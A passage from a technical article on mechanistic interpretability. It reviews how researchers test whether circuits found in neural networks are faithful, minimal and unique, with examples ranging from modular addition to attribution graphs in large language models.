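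Two of the six circuits come from transformers whose weights a compiler generated, so the correct circuit is known. The others perform induction, indirect object identification, a "greater-than" task and a docstring task. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number that gives a year after 1973. In the docstring task, a small transformer predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

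Each test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that researchers keep unless the data would be very unlikely under it. In the three strictest tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Conclusion if the data contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of examples | The circuit and the model perform differently |
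| Independence | With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's scores are unrelated to the full model's scores | The rest still holds information relevant to the task |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection matters more than removing a randomly added one, at least 90% of the time | The circuit contains an unnecessary connection |

For the minimality test, the researchers added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the connections that path had added, and recorded how much the score changed. This gave them a baseline for the effect of removing an irrelevant connection. Because they tested many connections in each circuit, they required stronger evidence for each one, so that a chance result would not make the circuit fail.

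| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits passed every test, which shows that a circuit can meet these standards. None of the four circuits found in trained models was equivalent to its model. The two from GPT-2 small failed every test, while the induction and docstring circuits, which come from much smaller transformers, each passed at least one.

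The equivalence test measures how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every example would fail, while one that scored 2 above it on half the examples and 2 below it on the other half would pass. Failing the test therefore doesn't mean that the circuit is a poor approximation.

Passing a test is also weak evidence for a circuit. With too few examples, the test won't reject the null hypothesis even if the circuit is bad, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect.

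They also ran more lenient tests that compare each circuit with 100 random circuits, built by adding random paths from the model's input to its output. A circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100 for researchers to conclude, at the usual 5% significance level, that it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. The induction and docstring circuits did better than random circuits with 30% of the model's connections, and the indirect object and greater-than circuits did better even than those with 90%.

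A circuit with most of the model's connections can still do badly if it lacks one that the task needs. If a task depends on exactly the connections in the proposed circuit, a random circuit should match the proposed circuit's faithfulness only when it contains all of those connections. Shi and colleagues compared the probability that a random circuit is as faithful as the proposed one with the probability that it contains the whole proposed circuit. The induction circuit fitted the expected pattern better than the docstring circuit.

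The results for removing a circuit were harder to interpret. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from outside it. When the random connections could also come from the circuit, this was still true of all but the docstring circuit. But for the indirect object and greater-than tasks, replacing every activation in the model with one from an altered sentence did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. Zero ablation did not produce this result, so Shi and colleagues warn against judging a circuit by the damage alone.

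The researchers also removed connections from the circuits one at a time, starting with those that mattered least. Removing about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, made little difference to faithfulness. These circuits contain much more of what the task needs than a random selection would, but they also contain many connections it doesn't need.

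Comparisons with random circuits and with untrained networks catch different mistakes. If a proposed circuit outperforms random circuits in the same trained model, the researchers have found connections that matter more than most, but they might still have described the computation wrongly. Applying the method to an untrained network shows whether it would produce the same algorithm from a network that has learned nothing. This is the more relevant check on a claim about what the components compute.

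### Guarantees over a range of inputs

Every test so far uses a sample of inputs, and a circuit might disagree with the model on an input that nobody tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that proves properties of neural networks to find circuits with guarantees over whole regions of input. For a set $\mathcal{Z}$ containing some chosen inputs and everything within a small distance of them, they require

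$$\left\| f_C(\mathbf{z}) - f_G(\mathbf{z}) \right\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{z} \in \mathcal{Z},$$

where $f_C$ is the circuit's output, $f_G$ the full network's output, and $\delta$ the largest difference they will accept. To check this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then tries to prove that the two outputs can't differ by more than $\delta$. Such programs often save time by calculating bounds on the output that are wider than necessary, so a failure to prove agreement doesn't always mean that the circuit and the network disagree.

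The first guarantee holds when the activations outside the circuit are replaced with fixed values. The second holds for every value the replaced components could produce on a region of inputs. This partly answers the objection by Miller and colleagues that a faithfulness score depends on the choice of ablation. The result no longer depends on one average or one sampled input, but it still depends on the region.

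Hadad and colleagues tested their method on image models that are standard in verification research. Circuits found by ordinary sampling stopped being faithful after extremely small changes to the input, while those found by the new method were provably robust. A slightly changed image is still an image. The method is harder to apply to language, because a small change to a token's vector usually gives a vector that corresponds to no token.

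They also distinguish four meanings of "minimal" with a toy network. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. The network combines all six components with this operation. Equal terms cancel, so the network's output is always $x_2$.

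| Type of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | $v_1$ |

In the second row, removing $v_2$ alone or $v_3$ alone gives the wrong output, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which gives the correct output. A test that removes one connection at a time, as Shi and colleagues' does, can't detect this kind of redundancy. The last two rows also show different circuits that compute exactly the same function, so a proof that a circuit always matches the network's output doesn't single out one mechanism.

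Stronger guarantees take more computation. Binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit using a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the network's size, but finding a locally minimal circuit can require a number that grows with the square of the size. For a network with 1,000 components, the first takes roughly ten checks and the second up to about a million. Each check may itself be a difficult verification problem.

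### Using a mechanism to prove accuracy

Researchers can also use their knowledge of how a network does a task to prove a lower bound on its accuracy from its weights, without running it on every input.

Suppose a network with a single attention head reads four pairs, each a label and an answer, then reads one of the four labels again and has to output the matching answer. If there are 64 possible labels and 64 possible answers, and no two pairs in an input share a label, there are about $10^{15}$ possible inputs. Running the network on all of them would prove its exact accuracy, but the proof would be very long.

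Now suppose the weights suggest that the head attends to the pair with the matching label and copies its answer. The researchers can then prove a bound from two tables with about 8,000 entries in total. In the QK table, they find that a matching label always scores at least 3 more than any other label. The head must then give the right pair at least

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + 3} \approx 0.87$$

of its attention. In the OV table, they find that full attention to an answer puts its logit at least 4 above every other, and that full attention to a wrong pair can put a wrong answer at most 6 above the right one. If nothing else affects the logits, the right answer leads by at least

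$$0.87 \times 4 - 0.13 \times 6 \approx 2.7,$$

so the network is correct on every input.

The proof is short because it combines the worst entries of both tables, which may never occur together. If one label scores only 1 more than its closest rival, the guaranteed attention falls to 0.48 and the guaranteed lead becomes negative. The network might still answer correctly for that label, but the proof guarantees correct answers only on inputs that ask about the other 63, which gives a lower bound on accuracy of $63/64$, or 98.4%.

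A longer proof can give a tighter bound. Suppose the researchers examine the weak label separately and find that only one other label comes so close to it. The only inputs still in doubt are those that query the weak label and also contain the other one. These make up 1 in every 1,344 inputs, so the bound rises to 99.93%. The researchers could keep adding cases to tighten the bound until they were checking every input.

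The quality of the bound a short proof can give therefore depends partly on how well the researchers understand the mechanism. If the head didn't match labels, the gap in the QK table would be small or negative for most labels, and the bound would be close to useless. But a poor bound doesn't prove the account wrong, because the proof has to assume the worst case for many small deviations that cancel out on real inputs. In a network with more heads and layers, each step adds another worst case, so the bound can become useless even when the description of the mechanism is nearly right.

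## Whether more than one circuit fits the same evidence

Proving that a circuit matches a network on every input in some range does not rule out that a different circuit matches it equally well. Researchers have met this problem with addition on a clock face, one of the simplest tasks they study.

### Clock and pizza

In modular addition, a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$. On a 12-hour clock, $10 + 3 = 1$. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered small transformers trained on this task in 2023 and described a method now called the clock algorithm. The network places each number on a circle, so that $a$ becomes the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number that emerges in training. It then adds the two angles with the identity

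$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

and a similar one for the sine. The logit of each candidate answer $c$ is $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. This method has to multiply numbers that depend on $a$ by numbers that depend on $b$, and attention can do that.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that give the same answers but seemed to use another method. A pizza network, as they call it, averages the two points instead of adding the angles. The average is

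$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),$$

so all pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre of the circle. The network only has to work out which line the average is on. Since the average can fall on either side of the centre, the network needs absolute values, which its MLP can easily compute. If $x$ and $y$ are the coordinates of the average, then

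$$|x| - |y| \approx \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b)),$$

because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. With a matching expression for the sine, the logit of $c$ comes out at about $\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

The logit is the same as in the clock algorithm except for the first factor, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour clock with $k=1$, this factor is 0.97 for $7+6$, 0.26 for $10+3$ and zero for $8+2$. The numbers 8 and 2 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle and carries no information about the sum. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $k$, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

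### The measurements that separated them

Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer whose attention pattern was fixed and uniform with a standard one, both trained with $p = 59$. Their two main measures were gradient symmetry and distance irrelevance. Gradient symmetry tests whether the same slight change to either number's vector has the same effect on a logit. It must if the network uses only the average of the two vectors. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, compared with its variation over all pairs. A low value means that the logit depends mostly on the difference, as the pizza formula predicts.

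| Measure | Pizza predicts | Clock predicts | Uniform attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | Close to 1 | Lower | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

They also removed all but one of the circles from the uniform-attention network. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at particular differences between the two numbers. The pizza formula then explained more than 99% of the variance in its logits, and the clock formula about 75%. With three circles the network reached 91.4%, while the standard network reached 100%.

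The two networks therefore gave the same answers but with different logits, so comparing only their accuracy would have missed a difference that was visible in their outputs. Zhong and colleagues also mixed uniform and learned attention in varying proportions, and found that networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as learned attention became stronger. The numbers lay on circles in only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task, so there may be further algorithms that nobody has described.

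### Whether the two algorithms are really one

The standard example of two mechanisms behind one behaviour is now itself in dispute. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that both kinds of network do the same thing. They looked at the input to each neuron in the first MLP layer. Earlier work had found that this is approximately $\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R)$, where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two numbers and the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are fixed for each neuron. If the two phases are equal, the input becomes

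$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi.$$

The neuron then depends only on the sum of the two points, which is twice their average. This is how the pizza algorithm starts. In the clock algorithm, the neurons would instead receive the cosine and sine of $\theta_a + \theta_b$, which no choice of phases produces.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the neurons by the circle they use and found that, in both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group. The inputs filled a disc, as averages of points on a circle do. Neurons in both networks were most active when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of a pizza circuit. Across hundreds of newly trained networks,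 equal phases were about as common with learned attention as with uniform attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more general account of what clock and pizza networks share. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify any whole number below 15. Both kinds of network use an approximate version of this. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, about four apart in one case, and the groups together identify one number. According to the paper, clocks and pizzas still have low-level differences.

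The disc is good evidence against the claim that the standard network multiplies before its MLP, the clock's essential step. It doesn't invalidate the earlier measurements. The standard network's gradients are much less symmetric, and the two kinds of network also differed slightly but significantly in how well their phases matched. Researchers still dispute whether such differences amount to two different algorithms. They can settle this only by stating which intermediate quantities each algorithm requires, and by that standard the case for two algorithms is now weak.

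### Counting every explanation

Modular addition raises the question of how many explanations would have passed if researchers had tested every candidate. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, answered this for networks small enough to search exhaustively. They borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a quantity whose value the data could in principle single out. An explanation is non-identifiable if incompatible alternatives meet the same criteria.

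Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes exclusive or (XOR). They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they listed all its circuits, kept those that gave every correct answer on their own, and looked for logic gates that matched each neuron's activations. Starting from an algorithm, they looked for neurons that matched its variables with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

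| Search | What passed |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR on their own | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits as logic gates | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Placements in the network of just two candidate algorithms | 159 |

One neuron can have several interpretations because its activation can take many values, while a logic gate outputs only 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if the researcher counts both 1 and 2 as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 counts. Both readings fit every activation. The two algorithms in the last row also differ in substance, since one checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on, while the other checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

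As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training the network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the count, presumably because less of the network was left unused. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

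These totals don't mean there were 45,543 interestingly different theories, because the count treats circuits that differ by a single connection as separate, although it also leaves out any gate spread over several neurons. A careful study would also use more criteria. The circuit search, for instance, required each circuit to work alone but didn't require the network to fail without it. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove some candidates, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single one out. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation.

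Méloux and colleagues describe two ways to respond when more than one circuit fits the same evidence. Researchers can accept any explanation that predicts what the network will do or lets them control it, and say openly that this is their aim. Wu and colleagues took this position in the dispute about patching along a direction. Researchers can also set a stricter standard. For example, they can require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including why the parts it leaves out don't matter, and to pass several independent kinds of test. Méloux and colleagues also allow that a unique explanation may be unattainable, just as classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

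When several explanations fit the same evidence, choosing between them matters most if they differ on something nobody has tested. If they predict the same behaviour on every input of interest, someone who only wants predictions can use any of them. But someone who wants to know what will happen after further training, or after removing a component, needs to know which one is right.

### The same method, different circuits

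In large models, researchers can't list every circuit, so they run an automatic method and usually report the one circuit it returns. A common method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates each connection's importance by multiplying the difference between its activations on two inputs by the gradient of the output, then keeps the highest-scoring connections. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages gradients over several steps between the two inputs.

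Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how far the resulting circuit depends on the data and settings. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}.$$

In one experiment, researchers drew 100 random samples, with replacement, from the same set of examples and used each sample to search for a circuit. Across three models and three tasks, the average index of overlap between circuits was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The average was 0.79 with new examples from the same generator and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts.

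Changing the method's settings could have a much larger effect. For the greater-than task in a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, one configuration returned 28 connections and another returned 10, with only three in common. Yet the two circuits had almost the same error rate. One gave a different answer from the model on 19% of inputs, and the other on 20%.

Part of the instability comes from the network itself. The exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small typically varied across inputs by about half its average, while the EAP estimates varied by more than their average. With this much variation, small differences between samples can move a connection above or below the cut-off.

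Unstable results don't show that a model has many valid mechanisms. In the same Llama model, the outputs of the circuits for indirect object identification differed from the model's on about 70% or more of inputs, whatever the settings. Differences among such poor circuits show that the method is unreliable on that task, not that the model has many ways of doing it. Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if resampling gives an average index above 0.8.

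### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Overlap is also a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same thing. Hanna and colleagues argued this in 2024, in the paper that introduced EAP-IG, and recommended comparing circuits by faithfulness instead. Two circuits could share 95 of 100 connections while one lacks the connection that carries the answer, or they could share very few and both work.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the input and keeping the task the same. A model saw a sequence of random words such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and had to continue with "D". The researchers made five datasets, four from words at different levels of frequency, from rare to common, and one from a mixture. They used ACDC, a method that goes through a network's connections and removes each one whose removal changes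 the output by less than a set amount. They ran it three times for each dataset on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

The models seemed at first to process rare and common words differently. In all five models, circuits for words in the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits for words in different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also larger than those for common words. In the largest model, a rare-word circuit had 92.1% accuracy on common words, while a common-word circuit had 71.7% accuracy on rare words.

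However, the difference in overlap was tiny. In the largest model, the average index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Even two searches on the same kind of word shared little more than half their connections. Of the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits, 1% to 2% were found in all three searches.

To test whether those connections were specialised for their band, the researchers started with the connections common to all five datasets and added the ones found only for, say, rare words. They then compared how much accuracy improved on rare words and on other words. If the added connections were specialised, accuracy on other words should have improved much less, but it improved 81% to 97% as much. The remaining difference disappeared when the researchers ablated with zeros instead of activations from other inputs.

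The circuits also shared connections. Those that appeared in the circuits for most of the datasets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Almost all the links between previous-token heads and induction heads, which make up the standard copying mechanism, appeared in the circuits for every dataset.

Good performance on other frequency bands would not by itself show that the circuits are one mechanism, because a circuit that matches tokens and one that does arithmetic on positions would both copy rare and common words and pass the transfer test equally well. The shared core is better evidence. Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between the bands and found them interchangeable. To check their tests, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. The tests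 detected the difference in six models where ablation had confirmed that the two rules used different components.

The tests could miss an advantage smaller than about one to three percentage points, and they did not cover specialisation at particular token positions or among the features inside a component. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, circuits again differed in structure and transferred well. However, the advantage of rare-word circuits over common-word circuits did not reappear in four of the five models. That advantage was probably a side effect of the rare-word circuits being larger.

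Researchers can therefore make two opposite mistakes, and avoiding one makes the other easier to make. The first is to assume that networks with the same behaviour have the same mechanism, as someone would if they compared only the accuracy of two networks on modular addition. The second is to infer a different mechanism from every difference in structure, as someone would if they compared the copying circuits only by overlap. They would then report a new mechanism each time they ran the search. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by asking whether the circuits compute different intermediate quantities, and testing this with interventions for which the rival accounts predict different results.

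The way researchers score a circuit can hide the problem. Many researchers select particular connections but then test the circuit with every selected component sending its output everywhere. In the copying study, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The score then barely depends on which connections were selected, because the test restores most of the connections that the search removed.

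### Networks with a known mechanism

None of these studies of trained language models could check its circuits against the model's true mechanism, because nobody knows it. Some researchers therefore build networks whose mechanism is known in advance. The compiler Tracr turns a written program into the weights of a transformer, and InterpBench is a collection of semi-synthetic transformers with specified circuits. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published in 2025, standardises how researchers compare methods for finding circuits and for locating the variables of an algorithm. On MIB, a version of EAP-IG did best on average at finding circuits. A method that fails on networks with known mechanisms is hard to trust elsewhere, but success is weaker evidence, because a built-in mechanism may be much tidier than one that a language model learns.

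*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the faithfulness score is higher for the better of two circuits that a search has already found. It uses ten InterpBench networks and four tasks with published circuits, including indirect object identification and greater-than.

The researchers first made alternative circuits without any search, by removing some parts of the reference circuit and adding the same number from outside it. They then gave each circuit two scores. The faithfulness score measured how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the full network's on one set of prompts. The behavioural score measured how often it gave the same answer as the full network on a separate set or, for the greater-than task, how often it gave a valid later year. A pair of circuits counted as misranked if the more faithful one had the lower behavioural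 score.

When the replacement activations came from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4% to 8% of pairs of altered circuits on the four published tasks. Among circuits found by four automatic methods for those tasks, the rate was 13% to 24%, depending on the method. With zero ablation, faithfulness misranked more than half of the altered pairs for the greater-than task, and the circuit it ranked higher was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average.

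The losses in the first two results were small, which makes those results less alarming. For the automatically found circuits, choosing the wrong one led to an average loss of between 0.9 and 2 percentage points. Each circuit had 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt this is about three to six answers out of 300. The definitions also make some disagreement likely. A circuit that lowers the right answer's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 may change the answer while barely affecting the faithfulness score, and one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6 may affect the score much more without changing the answer. The zero-ablation results can't be explained this way, and they give a strong reason not to rank circuits by that score.

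Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. When researchers replace everything outside a circuit, the parts inside receive inputs they would never normally get, and a circuit may score well because it handles those inputs well. To test this, they took 100 pairs that had stayed misranked on new prompts and restored some of the outside signals to their normal values. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, again on prompts not used in the search. In 60, restoring about 5% of the signal groups was enough. The restored signals may also have supplied information that the circuit could not compute, so the test helps diagnose the errors but does not provide a better score.

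The title suggests that the circuits found were compared with the true ones, but the study did not make that comparison. "Better" means that a circuit's answers, measured with the rest of the network replaced, were closer to the full network's answers. Even the published circuit for completing Python documentation gave the model's answer only 34% of the time, and three of the four automatic methods found circuits that averaged more than that.

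The InterpBench results include a clear case in which different circuits reproduce the same network's behaviour. For one network, 30 runs of EAP-IG returned 30 different circuits, so at most one can be identical to the reference circuit. Each had 127 connections, as did the reference. On average, they agreed with the network on 100% of test answers, and so did the reference. The circuits may still contain the same mechanism, because the benchmark itself lists only 20 connections for this network. The rest of the 127 came from keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, and many of those may do nothing.

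### Training networks with fewer connections

Another response is to change the network so that it has fewer possible circuits. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which almost all the weights are zero. An input with a zero weight has no effect on a neuron, so a neuron with five nonzero weights has only 32 possible combinations of working inputs, whereas one with 1,000 has more than $10^{300}$. They then pruned the network to only the parts needed to do a simple task well, and repeated this for several tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

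The resulting circuits were small enough to trace by hand, and many of their parts corresponded to simple concepts, such as whether a quotation mark is single or double. That is an advantage over circuits with hundreds of connections whose roles nobody can state. The results of Méloux and colleagues on training with several logic gates are consistent with this, since networks with less spare capacity had fewer valid explanations.

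Critics object that pruning can produce a circuit that the full network does not use. Pruning searches for a set of parts that can perform the task after the rest of the network is removed, and that set might work only because of the removal.

A pruned circuit can give the same answers as the full network while relying on a component that does nothing in that network. In a small invented example, the input $s$ is 0 or 1, and one component passes $s$ straight to the output. Another component, $D$, computes $\max(0, s - m)$, where $m$ is the output of an inhibitor and also equals $s$, so $D$ is always zero. The network adds the two components and answers "yes" if the total is above 0.75. Suppose a researcher keeps only $D$ and replaces the inhibitor and the direct component with their average of 0.5. When $s$ is 1, $D$ is now 0.5 and the total is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. When $s$ is 0, $D$ is 0 and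 the total is $0 + 0.5 = 0.5$. The pruned circuit therefore answers both inputs correctly.

This problem occurred in the XOR network, where deleting parts left 85 circuits that each worked on their own. They can't all be how the full network computes its answer. That network was not sparse, though, so we can infer little from this count about how often pruning a sparse network produces a misleading circuit.

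Removing only $D$ from the full invented network would expose the mistake, because nothing would change. Gao and colleagues made this kind of check and report that removing the circuit's parts damages performance on the task, which answers the simplest version of the objection. But a part can be necessary in the full network and still play a different role there than it does after pruning. To rule that out, researchers have to compare the part's activations and attention patterns in the pruned and full networks on the same inputs. Having few weights makes this comparison easier, but doesn't guarantee that the results from the two networks will match.

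## Evidence in large language models

The models that people use every day are much larger and denser than networks trained to have few connections. Their size makes their weights much harder to analyse, but interventions remain fairly easy. A two-layer model with 12 attention heads per layer has 144 pairs of an earlier and a later head that could compose. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers of 64 heads, which gives about 13 million such pairs. It also has MLPs between those layers of heads, and their effect can't be reduced to a product of weight matrices. A researcher only has to run the model again to patch a head's activation.

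Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested how well circuit analysis works on Chinchilla by studying how the model answers multiple-choice questions by letter. A 7-billion-parameter version did no better than chance on this task. They found 45 attention heads and MLPs that supplied 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter's logit. Patching all 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance. Some of the heads attended to the correct letter and copied it.

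The researchers found which heads matter but did not fully understand how they choose the letter. The heads' queries and keys seemed to represent a position in a list, such as "third option", but this explained only part of the heads' behaviour when random letters replaced A to D.

### How the case for induction heads changes with size

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning, using the strongest of their six arguments for each claim:

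| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence that Olsson and colleagues grade as causal comes from their ablations of small models. They trust ablations less in models with MLPs because the heads' contributions no longer simply add up. In an attention-only model with fixed attention patterns, these contributions nearly add up, so removing a head gives a good measure of its share. They point out that an MLP might use two heads and still work reasonably well with one, and removing single heads can hide this redundancy.

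For large models, the "medium" grade in the bottom row rests only on evidence that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time during training. The other arguments for this claim received lower grades. Changing the architecture gave weak evidence, examples of heads that match abstract patterns showed only that the claim was plausible, and the argument from small models to large ones was an analogy.

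Olsson and colleagues base the analogy on the large models looking like the small ones on every measurement they made. If a different mechanism took over as models grew, they would expect some sign of it, and they found none. The alternative they find most compelling is again that other kinds of composition form at the same time as induction, since larger models have more heads available for them. A count of induction heads wouldn't detect these other mechanisms, so similar measurements are weak evidence that they are absent.

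### Which heads matter for learning from examples

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task from the examples in a prompt to the new question. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", such a head might carry something like "give the opposite". Few heads belonged to both groups. Most induction heads were in the early and middle layers, and the function vector heads were slightly deeper. Ablating the function vector heads impaired in-context learning more than ablating the induction heads.

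This counts against the extrapolation from small models, but the two studies measured different things. Olsson and colleagues used a measure that mostly reflects copying, while the later study tested whether a model can do a task after seeing a few examples. Induction heads could matter much more for copying than for learning a task from examples.

The way researchers choose the heads also favours function vector heads. They identify induction heads from attention patterns. To identify function vector heads, they take a head's average output on prompts that demonstrate a task, insert it into prompts with scrambled examples, and measure how much this helps the model answer. Since function vector heads are chosen for their effect on these answers, they should score highly on a test that measures how much removing them damages similar answers.

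Induction heads and function vector heads are not entirely separate groups, since function vector heads tend to have fairly high induction scores. Sabry and Belz found that performance fell when they removed the heads with the highest induction scores, but some of those heads may also have been function vector heads.

### Tracing the computation for one prompt

In 2025, Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. Each graph describes the model's computation on a single prompt. To build these graphs, researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLPs. The replacement reads the same residual stream and approximates the MLPs' outputs with about 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. Features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things.

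For each prompt, the researchers then do the following:

1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the outputs of its MLPs.
2. Run a version with the replacement in place of the MLPs, keeping the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at the saved values.
3. Add an error term at each layer and token position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the replacement's.
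4. Calculate how much each active feature, input token and error term contributes to each later feature and to the logits.
5. Remove the least important parts and group related features by hand.

Because the attention patterns and normalisation are fixed, the contributions in step 4 add up exactly. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$C_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the paths from $s$ to $t$ that don't pass through another feature.

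The error terms guarantee that the altered model gives the original output, so matching that output is no evidence that the graph is right. If an MLP writes 5 along some direction and the features account for only 4, the error term supplies the other 1. The graph shows how much the missing part affects the answer, but not what it represents.

The model completes one of the prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, or it might have worked out the state first. According to the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also showed a weaker direct route from Dallas to Austin.

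To test the middle step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features from a similar prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, it should still have answered "Austin".

The contributions in the graph are prior evidence, since researchers calculate them from weights and activations. The names of the features are interpretations, based mainly on the texts that activate them. The swap is posterior evidence. Researchers perform it in the original model, not the replacement, and it tests the most important step but not every connection in the graph.

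The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how the model chooses where to attend. For induction, it could show information moving from "B" to the output, but not how the head found the token after the earlier "A". The researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. The Dallas example is therefore good evidence about one answer, but it doesn't show how often the method would explain others.

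### Connections that do nothing useful

Anthropic's researchers studied single prompts largely because of interference weights. These weights connect features without helping the network's predictions, and may harm them. They arise because a network represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then have to overlap, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others.

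Suppose a network has to pass on three features through two dimensions, and gives them directions 120 degrees apart. The weight from each feature to itself is 1, and the weight between any two different features is $\cos 120^\circ = -0.5$:

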